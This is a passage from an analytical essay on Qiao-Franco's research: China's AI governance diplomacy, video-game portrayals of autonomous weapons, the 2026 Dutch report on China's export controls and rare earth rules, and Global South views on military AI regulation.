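The argument corrects the naive view that communities simply grow out of shared work. Its weakness is that calculation and habit would lead diplomats to the same partners. If Chinese diplomats approach African governments first, that alone doesn't show whether they weighed the alternatives. A better test would be a case where the familiar partner was clearly the worse choice. If they still chose that partner, habit would be the more likely explanation.

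Other states also help set the boundary. Qiao-Franco's later report with van Beek describes China's turn to the South as partly a response to American technology restrictions and to coalitions built around "democratic values". In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration used the World Internet Conference to launch an AI committee of 170 members, including representatives of IBM, SAP and Cisco, but few senior Western officials attended the conference. The boundary therefore seems easier for companies to cross than for governments.

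It is also uncertain how many of the outer members belong to a community of practice. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that many countries in the Global South value independence because of their colonial past, and often combine Chinese hardware with American software. Such a country can vote with China on sovereignty and still run its own internet quite differently, so there is a stronger case for a shared position than for shared practices, at least outside the core.

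### AI weapons in video games

Qiao-Franco worked with Paolo Franco on popular culture, one of the settings in which AutoNorms looked for norms. Their article, "Insurmountable enemies or easy targets?", appeared in volume 55 of *Security Dialogue*. CORDIS dates it 2025, but the journal publishes one volume a year, and volume 55 is the 2024 volume. Their summary of the article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo followed in January 2025.

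In *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?*, Franco and Qiao-Franco (2025) studied 19 military-themed games through six months of netnography, which adapts ethnographic methods to life online. They watched hours of YouTube footage of people playing the games and commenting as they went, and read fan wikis, Reddit forums, developers' press releases and the gaming press.

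The article's subtitle refers to "translations" of weaponised AI. The word comes from actor-network theory, in which objects as well as people can influence events. Translation is how something changes as it passes from one participant to the next. For example, a scriptwriter imagines an unstoppable machine, a designer gives it poor aim and a weak spot, and the player learns to shoot the weak spot. Qiao-Franco had similarly traced how governments changed a UN definition of trafficking as it passed through ASEAN. In video games, some of the changes are made to keep the game enjoyable.

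Since the 2010s, such games have increasingly featured autonomous weapons. Four-legged robots hunt soldiers in the Arctic in *Ghost Recon: Future Soldier*, and swarms of drones attack Seoul in 2054 in *Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare*. The stories present these machines as a threat to humanity, which the developers intend as a warning.

The gameplay weakens the warning in the games' stories. Franco and Qiao-Franco observed that developers make the machines less dangerous, so players become skilled at destroying drones, tanks and robots in large numbers. A drone that never missed would suit the story, but few people would want to replay the level. The commercial pressure that brings the subject to millions of people also limits what they can learn about it.

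The choice of games affects this result. The argument fits games in which the player is a human soldier and the AI is the enemy. It may not hold where the player commands the drones, because their lethality is then part of the appeal. Players could instead learn that autonomous weapons are effective and obedient.

The study offers evidence of how some players react, but it does not measure a change in their opinions. Franco and Qiao-Franco report that people commonly first learn about AI in warfare through games, and that some players realise while playing how much deadlier AI could make a future war. But people who film themselves for YouTube are performing for an audience and may exaggerate both fear and boredom. Six months of watching also would not show whether either feeling lasts. In an experiment, researchers could assign some people to watch the story scenes and others to play the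 battles, then ask both groups whether states should ban autonomous weapons.

Any effect on policy is even more remote. Franco and Qiao-Franco say only that people can use the meanings in popular culture to support or oppose regulation. Watts and Bode examined the policy side in their 2023 article on *The Terminator* and the American debate over regulating autonomous weapons.

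## Radboud University and the study of China's export controls

Qiao-Franco was an assistant professor at Radboud by April 2024, according to the author note to her essay with Javadi on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). She works in the Department of Political Science at the Nijmegen School of Management. Radboud also lists her as an honorary senior researcher of AutoNorms, an advisory board member of the Leiden Asia Centre, and the principal investigator of a Dutch government-funded project on China's export controls. In spring 2026, her university page still described her Indo-Pacific textbook with Aleš Karmazin and Michal Kolmaš as forthcoming from Routledge.

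An export control is a state's legal restriction on selling certain goods or technologies abroad, and many cover dual-use technology. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China had resisted a broad ban partly because it feared limits on its civilian industry. The new project examined how China came to impose its own export controls.

### The 2026 report

Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) published the results as *Understanding China's Export Controls*. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs funded the work through the China Knowledge Network, which supplies research on China to all Dutch ministries. The network's secretariat also wrote a two-page summary under the same title (China Knowledge Network, 2026), which dates the report to April and says that the report's authors did not write the summary.

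Rogier Creemers, an assistant professor at Leiden University who studies Chinese digital policy and cybersecurity, led the project with Qiao-Franco, and Annelotte van Beek coordinated it. Creemers and Qiao-Franco wrote the opening chapter, and nine other specialists wrote the remaining seven. Qiaochu Zhang, who had worked with the AutoNorms team, covered Chinese technology transfers abroad.

The chapters on law and strategy rely mainly on statutes, ministry notices and Chinese scholarship. These documents show what officials are allowed to do, but less about how they decide on a particular licence. Three authors work at universities in China, which helps the report explain Chinese reasoning. However, the last chapter, by Chenghao Sun and Chong Wang, sometimes repeats the government's language about itself, as when it describes China as committed to "inclusive, equitable and sustainable" technology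 governance.

### From target to user

For decades China was mainly a target of other countries' export controls. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. During the Korean War they added a "China differential", which from 1952 barred the export to China of hundreds of items beyond those barred to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped it in 1957 and other allies followed. After President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, the United States wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and eased the controls further, then tightened them again after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

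China's own export controls, which date from the 1990s, at first mostly covered nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but the members of three other groups that coordinate export controls kept it out. China considered its exclusion discriminatory and suspected that the groups were a way to hold it back.

The United States then extended its controls from particular Chinese companies, such as ZTE and Huawei, to China's access to advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Qiao-Franco and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of Chinese export control law over the past decade almost entirely to these tensions.

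TikTok is an example of how the new controls could work. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the app, China updated its catalogue of controlled technologies for the first time in twelve years. The 23 new categories included the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's approval to sell it. Under the September 2025 settlement, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and charged the new American-controlled company to use it.

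### What the 2020 law changed

China adopted its Export Control Law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. Until then, separate regulations had covered nuclear items, missiles, chemicals and other goods. The law put them under one framework and added several powers:

- Exporters need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that it could endanger national security or help someone to build weapons of mass destruction.
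- The government can put foreign buyers on a "control list" and restrict or stop sales to them.
- Foreigners can be liable for breaking the rules outside China, for example by reselling a controlled Chinese item without permission.
- China may retaliate if another country "abuses" export controls to harm its security or interests.

The law does not define "national security" or "national interests", so officials can apply it to almost any technology they consider important. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 created a single list of about 700 dual-use items and allowed China to control foreign products that contain certain Chinese materials or depend on Chinese technology. The United States has similar rules, and the report describes much of the Chinese system as a deliberate copy of the American one.

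China first used the control list in January 2025. The table tracks the companies China listed that year, using announcements the report compiles up to November.

| Listed in 2025 | Companies | What happened by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 28 American | No change announced |
| 4 March | 15 American | China lifted the measures in November |
| 4 April | 16 American | China suspended the measures in May and extended this for a year in November |
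| 9 April | 12 American | China suspended the measures in May and lifted them in August |
| 9 July | 8 Taiwanese | No change announced |
| 25 September | 3 American | No change announced |

Of the 82 companies, 39 still faced the full measures. The suspensions and removals followed trade talks between China and the United States, which supports the report's argument that the list is a bargaining tool. A company that threatened China's security in early April is unlikely to have stopped by mid-May. The first 28 listings also did China little harm because the companies were all defence businesses that sold little there.

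### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electric motors and electronics. China has about 34% of the world's reserves but mines about 70% of the output and has more than 90% of the processing capacity. Its power therefore comes mainly from processing. A new mine elsewhere does little to reduce dependence on China if the ore still has to go there for separation.

In October 2025 China announced that companies abroad would need its permission to sell some products to each other if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the product's value. For a motor worth €1,000, the threshold would be €1.

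Suppose a Dutch company builds a chipmaking machine with magnets that contain a controlled Chinese metal, and sells it to a factory in South Korea. The company would need a Chinese licence if the metal exceeded the threshold, even though the machine never enters China. Chinese officials would decide case by case if the factory made the most advanced chips, and would normally refuse if the buyer were a foreign army. The company would also have to find out where its suppliers' suppliers bought their metals and give some of this information to the Chinese government.

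China suspended the October measures for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met on 30 October 2025, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The episode showed that China could threaten an entire supply chain and withdraw the threat within weeks.

The controls also serve industrial policy. Qiao-Franco and Creemers call this "upselling". A country earns more from batteries than from the minerals in them, and still more from electric cars. If foreign manufacturers struggle to get the materials, they may buy the finished product from China or move production there. This gives China a reason to keep some controls even when relations with Washington are good.

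### Retaliation or long-term strategy

Irekvist Rehn (2026), in *Technology as leverage*, disagrees with the emphasis on American pressure and describes the controls as the culmination of a long-standing strategy to link technology with national power and regime security. The difference matters for Europe because China might respond to restraint by others with restraint of its own if it were mainly retaliating, but it would continue a long-term strategy anyway.

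Qiao-Franco and Creemers allow for both explanations. They write that self-sufficiency was already a prominent goal before the American measures against Huawei, and that China built its system gradually over many years. Strategy seems to best explain why China built the system, while American actions seem to best explain why it used particular powers when it did.

The timing of a Chinese measure can be misleading, though, because Washington was taking so many measures of its own that almost any Chinese step would have closely followed one of them. In August 2023, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Haotian Qi, who wrote the report's chapter on weapons proliferation, notes that the requirement came days after the United States expanded sanctions on Chinese companies for aiding Russia. Qiao-Franco and Javadi, in their 2024 essay,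 instead linked it to American chip controls from October 2022 and an investment order from August 2023. But China had announced the licences in early July, so the August order cannot have caused them.

Contributors to the report also disagree about how much China still cares about the original purpose of export controls, which was to stop the spread of weapons. Qiao-Franco and Creemers write that this purpose has played no significant role in the new rules, and that China has not significantly updated its system because of the war in Ukraine. Qi sees a real improvement in China's compliance with weapons treaties and describes the 2023 drone controls, which China widened in 2024, as a response to the war. These controls require licences for certain high-performance drones and ban the export of civilian drones for military use. They are hard to reconcile with the opening chapter's claim that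 the war led to no significant update, although they do not show how many drones reached the front.

### Advice to European governments

Qiao-Franco and colleagues tell European governments that there is no cheap solution. They advise governments to identify where they depend on China, decide which risks are tolerable, and replace suppliers where they are not, for example by finding other sources of rare earths or processing them in Europe. They also recommend a more active industrial policy, faster and better coordinated use of the EU's trade laws, and closer contact with companies, which often notice shortages first.

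For the risks that remain, the report recommends "strategic indispensability", meaning that Europe should make things others cannot easily do without and be able to withhold them. Dutch machines for printing chips are an obvious example. But the Netherlands already restricts some sales of these machines to China, largely at American urging, and it cannot use sales it has already stopped as a threat. The report also wants Europe to be more cautious about the United States, which it calls "capricious" and "unreliable" under the second Trump administration.

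The authors want to avoid disputes like the Dutch one over Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take effective control of the company, fearing that its technology and production might move to China. On 4 October China banned exports of certain chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which threatened car production. The Dutch government suspended its measures in November. The report, which the Dutch government paid for, attributes part of the escalation to the government's poor diplomatic preparation and follow-up.

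Some of this advice will be hard to follow. The authors want governments to know enough about China "never" to be caught by surprise, but the law they describe is vague so that officials can change course quickly. Better knowledge of supply chains would show a government where it was vulnerable, but not when China would act. Qi's more modest proposals, such as minimum stocks of critical materials and deadlines for finding additional suppliers, may therefore be more useful. RSIS argues that China's leverage may also shrink with use, because each restriction makes buyers more aware of the danger of relying on one source.

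### The Global South and military AI

Global South initiatives on military AI are a stated focus of Qiao-Franco's research, but she has published little specifically on them so far. She makes her main argument in the Opinio Juris essay and a December 2024 chapter, both written with Mahmoud Javadi, a researcher on AI governance.

They describe a vicious circle. Rich states fear that rivals will use civilian AI for military purposes, so they restrict access to chips, software and research. Emerging powers then suspect that an agreement on military AI would become an excuse for further restrictions, and they cooperate less in negotiations. The resulting distrust gives the rich states another reason for controls.

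In their chapter *Bridging the Gap between the North and South in the Governance*, Qiao-Franco and Javadi (2024) write that many countries in the Global South support a ban on autonomous weapons because they cannot match the technology of richer states. They propose a multilateral framework open to all states, with fairer access to civilian AI and help for countries that lack expertise. They suggest starting with unofficial talks among scientists, engineers and business leaders, since these can continue when governments are barely speaking.

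Their practical case against controls on AI is strong in parts. Software crosses borders without passing through customs, inspectors cannot easily tell what a large program can do, and a customer abroad can use a system over the internet without possessing it. But this argument applies much less to chips, which are physical objects.

The evidence for the vicious circle is thinner. Qiao-Franco and Javadi cite China's abstention on a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, a year after the American chip controls. China's insistence on a narrow definition of these weapons could also explain the abstention. To distinguish between the two explanations, one would need to know whether Chinese officials raised the chip controls when they decided how to vote.

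The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) provide another test. About 60 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the outcome of the first summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and neither China nor the United States did. Both countries also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. China's withdrawal fits the vicious circle, but the withdrawal of the United States, which imposed the chip controls, does not.

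Kenya plans to host a later summit, which would be the first in the series held in Africa. In keeping with China's appeals to developing countries, Sun and Wang suggest that its export control system could offer the Global South an alternative to Western models. But the rare earth rules of October 2025 made no general exception for developing countries. A Kenyan manufacturer using Chinese magnets could have needed Beijing's permission to sell its products to a neighbouring country.
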